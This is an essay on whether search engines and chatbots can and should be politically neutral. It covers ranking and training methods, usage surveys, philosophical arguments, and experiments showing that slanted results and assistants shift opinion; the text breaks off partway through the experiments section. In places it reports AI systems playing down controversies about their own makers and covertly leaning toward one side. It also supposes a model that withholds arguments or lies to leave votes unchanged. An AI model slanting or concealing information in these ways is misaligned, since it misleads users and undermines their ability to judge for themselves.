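# Neutrality in search engines and chatbots: the ethical case for requiring it and whose worldview language systems carry

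## How search engines and chatbots use language models, and how many people rely on them

A search engine, such as Google or Microsoft's Bing, finds web pages and ranks them in response to a query. A chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, answers a question with newly composed text. Both now depend on language models, which are programs trained on text to predict the next piece of text. The two products increasingly overlap. Google shows a written summary above its links, and ChatGPT can search the web before it replies. People ask these systems about medicine, law, history and elections. Governments, companies and users ask that the answers be neutral, roughly meaning that they should not favour one side of a disagreement. Whether that is possible depends partly on how the systems work.

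### Finding pages and putting them in order

Archie, one of the earliest internet search tools, matched queries only against file names, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Search Engines and Ethics*. *Control Search Rankings, Control the World* (Coghlan, Chia and colleagues, 2025) divides a modern search engine into four parts. A crawler finds web pages and copies them into a collection. An index records which words occur in which pages, so that lookup is fast. A ranker scores the pages against the query, and an interface takes the query and shows the results.

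Traditional ranking systems score a page higher the more often it contains the words of the query, and they give rare words more weight than common ones. One standard formula multiplies the number of times a word occurs in the page by log(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of pages in the collection and *n* is the number that contain the word. In a collection of a million pages, a word that occurs in all of them gets a weight of log 1, which is zero, and a word that occurs in a thousand of them gets log 1,000, or about 6.9. So for the query "the tariff", "the" adds nothing and the score depends only on "tariff". Engines also consider how many other pages link to the page (the idea behind Google's PageRank), the standing of its author or institution, and its age.

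Search engines aim to rank pages by relevance, meaning how well a page fits the query. No formula can determine this, so people have to judge it. Google publishes 168 pages of instructions for its human assessors, and engines use judgements like theirs to tune their rankings. Coghlan and colleagues conclude that engines contain certain biases "by design", because the order of results depends on the criteria and on how individual assessors interpret them.

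Eye-tracking and click studies show that users give most of their attention to the top search result, and that attention drops quickly after it. Few users get past the six or seven results that fit on a desktop screen. Engineers account for this when they evaluate ranking systems. One popular measure divides the credit for each relevant page by log₂(position + 1), so a relevant page in seventh place earns a third of the credit it would earn in first.

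### From predicting words to answering questions

Word counting fails when a page and a query use different words for the same thing, or the same word for different things. It also ignores word order, so "flights from Lagos to London" and "flights from London to Lagos" look identical. Search engines began using language models in ranking to handle such cases. Google added one, called BERT, to its search engine in October 2019. Users still saw a list of links. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, wrote a reply instead. Microsoft put a chatbot into Bing a few months later, and in 2024 Google began showing AI summaries above its ordinary results in the United States.

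A chatbot writes by repeatedly predicting what text comes next. Given the words "The capital of France is", a language model assigns a probability to every piece of text that might follow. The probability is very high for "Paris", low for "Lyon", and close to zero for "banana". The software picks one piece, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. It produces an essay on immigration the same way, one piece at a time.

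The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, the model processes a very large collection of web pages, books and other writing, predicting each next word. The training software compares each prediction with the word that actually follows and calculates a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. A probability of one half gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. The software then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to reduce the penalty. After enough rounds, the model can continue almost any kind of text, but it is not yet much use as an assistant because it may continue a question with another question, as web pages often do.

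Post-training turns a language model into a chatbot. People or other models judge its answers, for instance by picking the better of two, and developers adjust the model to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. A chatbot's polite manner, its refusals and its tendency to set out both sides of a political question come largely from this stage.

A chatbot's answer also depends on text added when someone uses it. The company that runs the chatbot puts a system prompt before the user's question. These instructions, which the user usually can't see, may cover tone, the day's date or how to handle political topics. A model on its own has only what it learned in training, which stops at some date, so retrieval is used to add fresh material. The software turns the question into search queries, fetches pages and gives their text to the model, which composes an answer from the question, the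 instructions and the pages. A chatbot therefore often still uses a ranker, though the user no longer sees its list. The Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) points to another input, memory. ChatGPT draws on a user's earlier conversations, so two people who type the same question can get different answers.

### One answer in place of ten links

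A page of search results shows ten items by default, so even a hurried user sees several publishers' names and headlines and chooses among them. When a search engine or chatbot writes an answer instead, it makes that selection before the user sees the answer.

An AI product's answer may rest on as many sources as a traditional page of search results. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 151,872 answers to voters' questions from seven AI products carried 1,571,181 citations, or about ten each, which matches the number of links on a traditional results page. But a citation, unlike a headline, does not show the source's own words, so readers who do not click on it may see only the AI product's wording, however many sources the answer draws on.

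The other change is that the same program now selects the facts and words them. When a search engine returned a list of links, it selected the pages but publishers wrote them, and readers could see who had written what. When a program composes the answer, readers can't easily notice what it left out. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, gives an election example in which an answer names the Republican and Democratic candidates but omits the third-party candidates, leaving the voter thinking that only two people are running. Every statement in such an answer may be true. A ranked list could also have placed the third-party candidates far down, but a user who scrolled had some chance of finding them.

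### How many people use them

OpenAI says that ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 900 million in February 2026, according to a Chinese news brief of December 2026, DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. ChatGPT handles about a fifth as many search queries as Google, counting only those for which it looks up information on the web and not requests for writing or code. That comparison comes from an OpenAI executive's remarks in an automatically generated brief, DoNews' *ChatGPT周活跃用户达12亿，搜索量达谷歌五分之一*, and is best treated as a rough guide.

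The most detailed national figures are American. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, which found that 49% use chatbots and 24% use them every day. Searching for information was the most common purpose Pew asked all adults about, at 42%, while 13% used chatbots to get news. Among adults under 50, 57% use ChatGPT, compared with 28% of those aged 50 and over. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that the share who get news this way has risen since 2025, and that 57% of them say they run into inaccurate information there at least sometimes.

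Many more people encounter a language model without opening a chatbot. Eddy (2026) reports in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that by August 2026, 77% of US adults came across AI summaries in search results at least sometimes, up from 65% a year earlier. The share who see them often or extremely often rose from 45% to 59%. Eddy notes that the summaries may have become more common, people may have become better at noticing them, or both. In the February survey, 60% said they read such summaries and another 10% were not sure whether they had. According to the newsletter piece *voters are using ai to fact check*, a consequence for elections is that people will take in an AI answer and "just think they Googled something".

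Estimates of how many US adults have used AI for election information range from 8% to 40%. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports the 8% figure, from a Pew survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October 2026. The 40% figure comes from the National Conference on Citizenship, a civic non-profit, and the Carter Center, which observes elections. The Center for Information Technology Policy compares the two estimates and attributes the range to "how you ask".

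Pew asked only whether people were using chatbots at the time for information about the 2026 elections. This excluded summaries at the top of Google pages, general curiosity about politics, and past use, such as trying a chatbot once in 2024. Relaxing any of these conditions raises the figure. In a May poll of registered voters, reported in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), 15% planned to seek political information from chatbots. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) covers politics in general and found that about 56% of adults never use chatbots to inform themselves about it, which leaves up to 44% who do so at least occasionally. The different scope of the questions could explain the whole gap between Pew's 8% and Verasight's 44%, even if people's behaviour was the same.

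Wording may not fully explain why the surveys differ. If 49% of adults use chatbots, about four in five of them would have had to ask for election information to reach 40% of all adults. Pew's figure is 15% of users, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a local news report on the October survey. The surveys with higher numbers may have reached people who are keener on AI, or their respondents may also have been thinking of search summaries.

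The 8% figure is the better measure of deliberate consultation during one campaign. Of that group, 76% wanted to know candidates' positions, 71% were checking something they had heard or read, and 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for. That last group is roughly 3% of all adults. The 8% figure almost certainly understates how many voters might read a slanted answer, because it leaves out the summaries that three-quarters of the country sees.

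### Neutral, objective, accurate, fair

People who complain about such answers use several words as if they meant the same thing. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) asked 1,036 US adults what matters in information that people consider factual. Of these, 63% said it was extremely or very important to give more than one viewpoint, and 56% said the same about leaving out opinions. But information can be factual and give only one viewpoint, as a bus timetable does if the buses run at the listed times.

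A statement is accurate if it matches the facts. Neutrality means not taking sides. A friend who hears a couple argue about whether to move to the country, and backs neither of them, is neutral. Objectivity means basing a judgement on the evidence and not on one's own interests or preferences. A mechanic is being objective when she tells a customer that the car needs no repair, even though a repair would have earned her good money. Fairness means treating everyone by the same standard. A teacher who marks every exam with the same key is fair, even though some pupils pass and others fail.

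An answer can often be accurate or objective without being neutral. A list of one candidate's failures can be entirely accurate and still favour the candidate's opponents. The statement that vaccines do not cause autism is accurate and objective, but it is not neutral between people who believe it and people who deny it. A system can also be objective about facts, such as how a minimum wage affects employment, without being neutral about values, such as how much low pay matters. Anyone who demands neutrality therefore needs to specify which sides they mean and by what standard a system would count as favouring one.

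Two claims dominate the argument about search engines and chatbots. The first is that they should be neutral, because so many people consult them and experiments suggest they can shift opinions. The second is that they cannot be neutral, because every ranking puts something first and every answer leaves something out. If the second claim is true without qualification, the first is false, because nobody has a duty to do the impossible.

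## The ethical arguments for requiring neutrality, and the replies to them

There are five common arguments for requiring search engines and chatbots to be neutral. They concern the power of the companies, the autonomy of users, equal respect for people who disagree, the value of a source that all sides trust, and John Stuart Mill's view that people should hear opposing opinions at their strongest. The arguments support different duties, and the first two support openness and accountability at least as much as neutrality.

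### Power that nobody voted for

The argument from power has three premises.

1. A few private companies decide much of what billions of people read.
2. Those people did not choose the companies' managers and cannot remove them.
3. Nobody should use power of that kind to favour one side of a public disagreement.
4. Therefore the companies should keep their search engines and chatbots neutral.

The philosopher Hinman, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, gives four reasons why search companies have special responsibilities. First, the web would be almost useless without search engines. Second, citizens need accurate information to make decisions. Third, students consult search engines more often than they visit libraries. Fourth, the companies exist mainly to make a profit, which Hinman considers quite proper but hard to reconcile with the other three points. He calls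 their control of knowledge "a public trust" held by private companies.

Chatbot companies go further, because they also write down the values they want their products to express. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, describes the company's vision for its model's character. Anthropic calls the document the "final authority" on that vision, but users did not vote on it. OpenAI has applied a version of the power argument to itself. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's rules for its models, rejects training them to decide which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's own view of what is good for society. Doing so would put OpenAI in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

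The third premise is the weak point. The usual remedy for unelected power is accountability, and accountability need not produce neutrality. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) starts from much the same observation, that the rules of platforms and model developers work like public rules because they settle whose speech gets attention and what people can come to know. But it concludes that the public should help write those rules, through binding legal limits and channels for contesting them. A public with that power might well choose rules that take sides, for instance in favour of vaccination or a national language.

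So neutrality is best seen here as a stopgap. As long as nobody can hold a company to account, favouring no side is the least dangerous way for it to use its power, though it still decides what counts as a side.

### Slant that the user cannot see

One argument for requiring neutrality is based on autonomy, a person's ability to run her life by her own values. The argument is that people form their own opinions only if they can judge what is influencing them, and users of a search engine or chatbot usually can't see a slant, so whoever runs the system should not slant it. A reader of a party newspaper can allow for its politics, but someone who asks a chatbot which of two tax plans would cost her less has no way of knowing that the answer leaves out a deduction in one of them.

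Hidden slant is a real concern. Google's founders wrote in 1998 that they expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers", and that even experts would find this hard to detect. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports that some AI systems play down controversies about the companies that made them. It also notes that many AI companies publicly say their models are neutral or that they are trying to make them neutral. xAI, for example, describes its chatbot Grok as "politically neutral". Such claims give users less reason to check for slant.

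But the argument can't apply to every influence on opinion. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, considers a model trained so that talking to it has no effect on how people vote. Such a model would have to withhold good arguments, and perhaps lie, whenever the truth might change someone's mind. A user who moves towards a candidate after talking to a chatbot may have been manipulated or may have learned something.

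Philosophers have had a similar dispute about governments, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes. Waldron objects that a state which rewards some ways of life and penalises others treats the citizen "as someone incapable of making independent moral decisions". Sher replies that every government shapes its citizens' preferences whether it means to or not, so doing it on purpose takes no further autonomy away. A search company could make the same reply, since every ranking steers its readers somewhere. But the reply would help the company little, because opponents can find a government's opera subsidy in the public budget and attack it, while no public record shows them a tilt in a ranking.

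The autonomy argument is therefore strongest against concealment. Elgesem, another philosopher of search, argues that companies may keep their algorithms secret but should publish their policies and follow them, a duty that fits this argument well. Publishing policies may not be enough, however. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that labelling a biased answer helps users interpret it but does not remove any harm it may do. A policy page would help even less than a label if hardly anyone read it.

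### Equal respect and the neutral state

The third argument borrows from political philosophy the doctrine of liberal neutrality, which holds that a state should not take sides between its citizens' ideas of a good life. Arneson's *Liberal neutrality on the good* explains that the doctrine's defenders see it as an extension of religious toleration. A state that does not tell people which god to worship should not tell them whether to live for work, family or art either. The best-known defenders are the American philosophers John Rawls and Ronald Dworkin. As Rawls formulates it, the state should do nothing intended to promote one overall view of life and morality above another.

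Applied to search engines and chatbots, the argument runs:

1. People who reason carefully and in good faith still disagree about values.
2. An institution that serves all of them, and backs some against the rest, treats the rest as less than equals.
3. A widely used search engine or chatbot is an institution of that kind.
4. Therefore it should not take sides on questions of value.

Rawls's "veil of ignorance" gives the second premise some support. He asked which principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Someone who did not know whether she would support or oppose legal abortion would be very unlikely to choose a chatbot that argued for one side.

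Joseph Raz, the doctrine's leading critic, thinks the second premise confuses respect for people with respect for their opinions. People can change their minds, so a state that favours a sound view and honestly gives its reasons appeals to its citizens' ability to reason, and arguably respects them. Nussbaum answers that some beliefs are so much a part of a person's search for meaning that the state demeans the person when it disparages the belief. A chatbot that tells a devout Catholic her view of abortion is wrong attacks something close to her identity, but one that tells a motorist congestion charges are fair probably does not. So the argument supports neutrality on a narrower range of questions than its defenders usually claim.

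One objection to the third premise is that a company is not a state. Much of the case for liberal neutrality depends on states' use of force. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *A Political Liberal Interpretation of Liberal Neutrality* (2012) argues that because people are free and equal, anyone who coerces them owes them a justification they have reason to accept. But a user who dislikes a chatbot can stop using it. Fisher and colleagues say that the principles behind state neutrality "also apply to private actors such as AI developers", but they do not argue for this claim.

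One reply is that search engines and chatbots are not always easy to avoid. Google has more than 90% of the search market in the European Union, and its AI summaries reach people who never asked for them, though this still falls well short of coercion.

A better reply bases the duty of neutrality on what a company offers to do, rather than on a comparison with the state. A football referee cannot coerce anyone as a state can, and the teams are free to leave the league, yet a referee who favours the home side wrongs the visitors because she accepted a role that both sides rely on. By the same reasoning, a company that offers its product to everybody as a general source of information takes on a duty of impartiality, while a company that openly sells a socialist or a Christian chatbot does not.

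### Neutral reasons and neutral effects

Gaus, in *Liberal Neutrality*, complains that most political philosophers know whether they are for or against neutrality, but that there is considerable confusion about what it is. The main distinction is between neutrality of justification, where the reasons for a policy include no judgement that one side's view is better, and neutrality of effect, where the policy leaves neither side better off relative to the other.

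Suppose a search engine ranks pages by the number of links to them, and people in a city are arguing about a new airport runway. Airlines, business groups and newspapers have published 60 pages in favour, with about 500 links each. Residents have published 60 pages against, with about five links each. The engine's designers have no opinion about runways and chose the rule because well-linked pages tend to be useful. All of the top ten results favour the runway. Few users look further down, so a rule chosen for neutral reasons leads most of them to read only one side's case.

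The designers need not equalise the effects, however. Patten argues in another article, *Liberal Neutrality*, that almost no policy would count as neutral by this standard. Even basic freedoms have unequal effects, because boring and unpopular ways of life lose members once people may leave. A search engine that aimed at equal effects would have to find out how each page changed its readers' opinions and then reorder the results until nobody's mind changed, so it would hide good arguments, as Stray's model does.

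A requirement to have neutral reasons, however, is too easy to meet on its own. Patten imagines legislators who don't believe a church's teachings but make it the official religion because they expect this to strengthen the state's authority. Their reasons are neutral between religions, but hardly anyone would call the policy neutral. Similarly, a search engine might put one party's pages first because that party's supporters click on more advertisements.

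Patten's solution is a third standard, neutrality of treatment, which requires an institution to give rival views equivalent help and put equivalent obstacles in their way. His example is a local authority that opens a field to any team sport. Many residents want to play softball and only a handful want cricket. The authority has treated both groups equally, even though the softball players get games and the cricketers may never raise a team.

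Patten describes several ways to achieve this, and two of them fit search engines and chatbots. An institution can apply one general rule to everybody, as the authority did with the field, or it can provide matching benefits, such as a skateboard park for some residents and a swimming pool for others. A search engine can use a general rule because other people wrote the pages. A chatbot writes the answer itself, so it has to provide matching benefits. This means presenting each side's case at similar length and with similar care, and being equally willing to help users argue for any side.

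Anyone who requires neutrality has to choose among these standards. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) attributes to Rawls the view that neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect cannot all hold at once. Equal treatment looks like the most workable choice for search engines and chatbots, because an outsider can check it without knowing the designers' intentions or measuring readers' opinions.

Patten also answers the complaint, which Fisher and colleagues repeat, that neutrality itself favours values such as tolerance and civility. (Some critics go further and hold that no answer can be neutral in any sense.) Patten agrees that neutrality favours such values, but replies that a party can be neutral for a partial reason. A country that stays out of a quarrel between Denmark and Norway because it wants to remain friends with Sweden is still neutral between Denmark and Norway. Because neutrality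 serves other values in this way, Patten treats it as a weighty duty that stronger reasons can override, and he does not extend it to views that would deny other people the freedom to live by their own.

### One source for everyone

The argument from trust is more practical than the others. People on opposite sides of a dispute can deal with each other more easily if they share a source of information, but they stop trusting a source that they think is against them. Some widely used systems should therefore be ones that all sides find fair. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, draw this view from the practice of mediators, who stay neutral to keep the confidence of both parties. They prefer one AI source "that everyone trusts" to several conflicting ones, each trusted by a different hostile group.

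*The emergence of polarised groups through source filtering* (Jansson and Hattiangadi, 2025) suggests what might otherwise happen, using a mathematical model of people who decide what to believe partly by who is speaking. The model does not assume that anyone is irrational or cut off from information. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *How polarized groups form when we care more about who is speaking*, this filtering quickly splits a population into two camps that disagree on almost everything, including unrelated topics.

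Actual audiences look less divided than the model's. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre, reports that in studies of Britain, the United States and other countries, only small minorities, often a few percent, get news exclusively from partisan sources. People who rely on a single source mostly choose a popular one with a politically mixed audience. These findings make the danger look less urgent. They also suggest that shared sources help keep the camps from forming, which is a reason to want chatbots to become shared sources too.

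On average, Americans in one study rated balanced AI answers only slightly below answers that took their own side. Stray and colleagues asked 7,434 people to rate answers on 20 disputed issues, such as gun control and the minimum wage. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers written from the reader's own side scored about 0.75 on average. Answers that gave each side a short paragraph scored 0.68 with people on the conservative side of an issue and 0.69 with people on the liberal side. The drop was larger on abortion, where conservatives' approval fell by 26 percentage points. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". Because participants rated single answers, the study shows that people tolerate balance but doesn't show that it builds trust over months of use.

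The argument has two gaps. Neutrality may not be necessary for trust. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that a mediator with open ties to one party can sometimes succeed. People can also trust a source that doesn't deserve it, and if everyone relies on one source and it is wrong, everyone makes the same mistake.

### Mill and the partisan alternative

Mill argues in *On Liberty* (1859) that listeners benefit from hearing opposing views, because any opinion may be false, and a person who holds a true one without knowing the best case against it does not really understand why it is true. She should therefore hear those views "in their most plausible and persuasive form". If a user asks a chatbot why anyone would oppose a carbon tax, this argument would require it to give reasons that an informed opponent would recognise as her own, not just to avoid insulting either side.

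*State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty* reports the philosopher Charles Larmore's objection that Mill's case depends on the value of individuality, the idea that people should work out their own way of living, which plenty of reasonable people don't accept. Someone who thinks faith matters more than inquiry may see no benefit in hearing the best arguments for atheism. Patten's reply about Denmark and Norway also applies here, since a rule can be neutral between opinions even if the reason for having it is not. But Mill's argument will not persuade everyone to adopt the rule.

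A greater difficulty is that Mill did not think one impartial teacher was enough. In the same passage he says that people must hear opposing arguments from those who actually believe them and will do their utmost to defend them. This seems to support having several chatbots, each committed to a different view, more than having a single balanced one.

Fisher and colleagues call a version of this idea "neutrality through diversity", meaning that no single system needs to be neutral if the systems in use differ enough. Competition between openly partisan systems would also suit users, who, as Fisher and colleagues note, prefer models that reinforce their own views. But that preference also undermines the idea, because a debate educates only people who listen to both sides. If conservatives ask only the conservative chatbot and liberals only the liberal one, neither group hears the other side's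 arguments, even though both chatbots are available.

Stray and colleagues accept that there are good reasons to build AI systems for advocacy and activism. They claim only that several widely used and trusted neutral systems are an essential public good. This seems about right, and the downside of balance was modest in their survey, which suggests that neutral systems could compete with partisan ones.

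Fisher and colleagues count companies' free-speech rights among the reasons against requiring neutrality. E. Goldman, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defends bias in search engines as the "unavoidable consequence" of editorial control, much like a newspaper's choice of front page. But however far the law treats rankings as speech, a right to speak limits what a government may force an owner to do and doesn't settle whether the owner is acting well. It also doesn't normally excuse false advertising, and a company that sells its chatbot as neutral and then biases it has misdescribed its product.

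### Does neutrality favour the way things are?

When two sides are unequal, treating them alike may preserve the stronger side's advantage. The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon makes this criticism of formal equality in general, and Fisher and colleagues apply it to inaction. In their example, a user asks how much of a budget should go to schools, and a cautious chatbot replies that the current figure is 30%. The reply is accurate and avoids the question, but it may look like an endorsement of that figure.

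Stray and colleagues offer three replies. Minorities are often the less powerful side, and giving each side equal weight gives a small side more weight per person. Favouring the weaker side would drive the other side away, which would defeat the purpose of a shared source. People also often disagree about which side is weaker.

The first reply does not address MacKinnon's central case, the position of women, because women are about half the population and gain nothing from a method that protects small groups. The second assumes that the argument from trust has already succeeded. The third is the strongest, because in disputes over policing or immigration both sides often see themselves as the one without power, and a developer who wanted to help the less powerful side would first have to decide which side that was.

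Trying to correct for inequality is controversial. *Public justification and normatively meaningful bias* (2025) argues that the dominant accounts of algorithmic bias assume an egalitarian theory of justice, which some reasonable people reject. On that view, demanding that a developer fix a "biased" system may impose a disputed theory on others.

Defenders of neutrality do better to concede part of the objection, because equal treatment does tend to preserve existing advantages, as the runway example shows. If other reasons can override the duty to be neutral, as Patten thinks, sufficiently serious injustice may be one of them.

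### Servant, librarian, journalist or teacher

The last objection is that neutrality may be the wrong virtue for some of the jobs a search engine does. Coghlan and colleagues describe four roles a good search engine might play, modelled on an older account of how doctors may relate to patients. They discuss the query "COVID-19 vaccination alters DNA in humans", for which the roles would lead to quite different results.

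| Role | What the engine tries to do | What the user would see |
|---|---|---|
| Customer Servant | Return exactly what the user typed | Pages that contain those words, true or false |
| Librarian | Work out what the user really wants, from context and past searches | Pages that fit the user's likely purpose, without judgement |
| Journalist | Give a basic and balanced understanding as well | Accurate pages moved up and some misleading ones moved down |
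| Teacher | Improve the user's knowledge and even character | Expert pages, explanations of how conspiracy theories start, and little or no misinformation |

Only the Librarian is close to neutral in the ordinary sense, and Coghlan and colleagues think that ordinary search engines play this role for most queries. They don't choose one role for all cases, but suggest that respect for autonomy favours the Librarian in most circumstances, and that the danger of infecting other people might justify the Journalist in a pandemic. This follows Mill's harm principle, which allows interference with a person's liberty only to prevent harm to others. They think the Teacher is a disproportionate way to protect users from harm, and most people who wanted to know whether a vaccine was safe were not asking to be taught virology.

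The roles change the scope of the duty to be neutral but do not remove it. Much of the difference between the Journalist and the Librarian concerns facts and dangerous errors, where giving both sides equal space can mislead. Many disputes are of another kind, and a good teacher who corrects a pupil's belief that vaccines alter DNA still does not tell the class how to vote. The two kinds are not perfectly separate, because the Teacher in Coghlan and colleagues' account also promotes moral virtue, for instance by steering students away from Holocaust denial.

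Coghlan and colleagues expect language models to move search towards the Teacher, because a chatbot selects content that users once chose from a list of links, and follows its developer's rules about which content is inappropriate. If they are right, the demand for neutrality on questions of value becomes more pressing as chatbots replace those lists.

### Neutral for which public?

A system that answers people in almost every country has power over many who have little say in it. A voter in California can press her representatives to regulate a Californian company, but a user in Kenya or Peru has little influence over the company or the government that supervises it most closely. The argument from power therefore implies that global reach strengthens the duty to be neutral.

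It also makes the duty harder to define. Stray points out that Google Maps shows different borders depending on the user's country. Users in each country get the map they expect, but Google has not been neutral between the countries, since it has told each one that its own claim is right. When Google entered the Chinese market in 2006, it agreed to follow the government's censorship rules. Its defenders argued that Chinese users would still have access to more information overall, and critics replied that the company was helping the censors. Google could have refused, as it later did, but neither choice was neutral between the Chinese government and its opponents.

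Even deciding which sides to include depends on the choice of public. Stray and colleagues suggest a rule from the theory of fair representation. If an answer has room for *k* positions and the population is *n*, any like-minded group of at least *n*/*k* people deserves a place. With room for four positions in a country of 40 million, the threshold is 10 million, so a movement of 12 million people qualifies. With the world's population of about 8 billion, the threshold is 2 billion, and the same movement is too small to qualify.

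Developers probably can't find a single neutral point for the whole world, but neutrality still has meaning across borders because they can identify the parties to each dispute. On a question about one country's pension system, the parties are that country's citizens. In a border dispute, they include both countries, and a neutral answer would give users in both the same account of each claim.

### What the law could require

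The arguments differ in how much government enforcement they would justify. The argument from autonomy makes a good case for a law against deception. A legislature could require companies to publish their policies on political content and to follow them, as Elgesem proposes, without deciding which policies are right.

The argument from power supports legal oversight, and in some areas a narrow duty of neutrality. *Corporate Loyalty* describes a California bill that would stop large technology companies from favouring their own products on the platforms they operate. The bill involves two easily identified sides, the company and its competitors. Enforcing political neutrality, by contrast, would require officials to decide what the sides of each question were and whether an answer had been fair to them. Coghlan and colleagues warn that governments may also try to influence the public through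 search engines. A law that let a ministry make these judgements would transfer unaccountable power from the companies to the ministry.

Equal respect justifies a legal duty of neutrality when the state runs a search engine or chatbot, or pays for one with taxes, because the original case for liberal neutrality then applies directly. For private companies, it supports only a professional norm like the one that binds referees and mediators. The arguments from trust and from Mill also support only a norm, because they show that balanced systems do people good, which is not enough to justify forbidding unbalanced ones.

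Companies have begun to adopt such norms. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI encourages its models to answer politically sensitive questions thoughtfully, "without promoting any particular agenda". OpenAI wrote that rule and can change it at any time. A disclosure law would not prevent this, but users would at least find out about the change.

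## How far slanted rankings and answers move opinion

Much of the case for neutrality assumes that slanted results change what people think. Researchers have tested this on search engines whose results they reordered, on chatbots that lean to one side without being told to, and on models told to argue for a side. The effects differ so much that a finding about one of these systems is a poor guide to the others. A chatbot told to persuade can move opinion considerably in a few minutes, while the lean of a chatbot that is just answering questions seems to have much less effect, and perhaps none.

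### Reordered search results

Epstein and Robertson (2015) reported in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* that ranking pages favourable to one candidate first could raise that candidate's support among undecided voters by 20% or more. The increase reached 80% in some demographic groups. Their five experiments involved 4,556 people in the United States and India.

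Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, applied the same method to questions other than elections. In March 2016 they recruited 378 Americans who said they had no strong beliefs about artificial intelligence. Participants read one paragraph in favour of AI and one against it, answered questions about their views, and then had up to 15 minutes to use a mock search engine with 30 real web pages. One group saw the most favourable pages first, another saw the same pages in the opposite order, and a control group saw favourable and unfavourable pages in alternation. Everyone then answered the same questions again.

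Of the 246 people in the two groups with biased rankings, 124 chose the favoured view before searching and 155 did afterwards. Epstein and Li call this a 25% increase, since the extra 31 people are a quarter of 124. As a share of all 246, support rose by about 13 percentage points, from 50% to 63%. By Epstein and Li's measure, the increases on two other topics were 31% for fracking and 18% for whether people are born gay.

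The 20% figure from 2015 is also a relative increase. If undecided voters start out evenly divided, a 20% increase means ten more in every hundred choose the favoured candidate. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper in the same series, describes the 2015 finding as a shift in the preferences of "between 20% and 80% of undecided voters", which makes the effect sound about twice as large as it was.

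Balanced rankings also moved opinion in the fracking experiment, so the content of the pages mattered as well as their order. The control group, which saw pages from the two sides alternately, moved 0.7 points against fracking on an 11-point scale. People who saw pro-fracking pages first moved 0.7 points towards fracking, and people who saw them last moved 1.8 points against it.

Epstein and his collaborators have reproduced the effect several times. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) reported a 39% shift in voting preferences in a replication that was part of a project with 3,600 people in 39 countries. Repetition seems to strengthen the effect. In *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, the favoured candidate gained 14% after one biased search and 23% after three.

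Experiments of this kind probably overstate what a biased search engine could do to an electorate. Epstein and Li's participants had no firm opinions, consulted nothing else and answered minutes after searching, whereas voters also see advertisements and news, talk to friends and have weeks to forget what they read. The experiments also don't show that any real search engine has favoured a candidate. On competing influences, Epstein and Li reply that a campaign can answer a hostile advertisement with one of its own but can't answer a ranking. By their figures, a single search engine handles about 92% of searches outside mainland China.

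### Writing assistants that take a side

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested text in favour of social media, some had one that suggested text against it, and the rest wrote alone. The science writer Patricia Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it. They were also significantly more likely to say they held the same opinion.

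The follow-up study *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which AI writing assistants offered biased autocomplete suggestions to 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing in education and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, a news summary, reports that attitudes shifted by about half a point on a five-point scale and that the shift appeared even when people did not accept the suggested text.

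Half a point is a large shift for a tool that nobody was using to get an opinion. But the experimenters chose each assistant's side, so the results show what a deliberately biased assistant can do, and a commercial assistant's default lean may have quite a different effect. Participants also wrote about the disputed topic itself, whereas much of what people write with an assistant's help, such as an email about a meeting, has no political content to slant.

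### Chatbots with only their ordinary slant

In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) asked 935 registered US voters to divide 100 points between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, then the presumptive nominees for president. Then 695 of them discussed the candidates' policies with one of three chatbots over five exchanges, while the other 240 wrote down their political thoughts instead. The researchers did not tell the chatbots to persuade anyone, but all three wrote more favourably about Biden.

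Among people who used a chatbot, the average allocation to Biden rose from 50.8 to 52.4 points. Compared with the control group, the increase was 1.5 to 2.3 points, depending on the model. The average rose from 8.1 to 10.6 among Trump supporters and from 50 to 54.2 among neutral participants, but did not change among Biden supporters.

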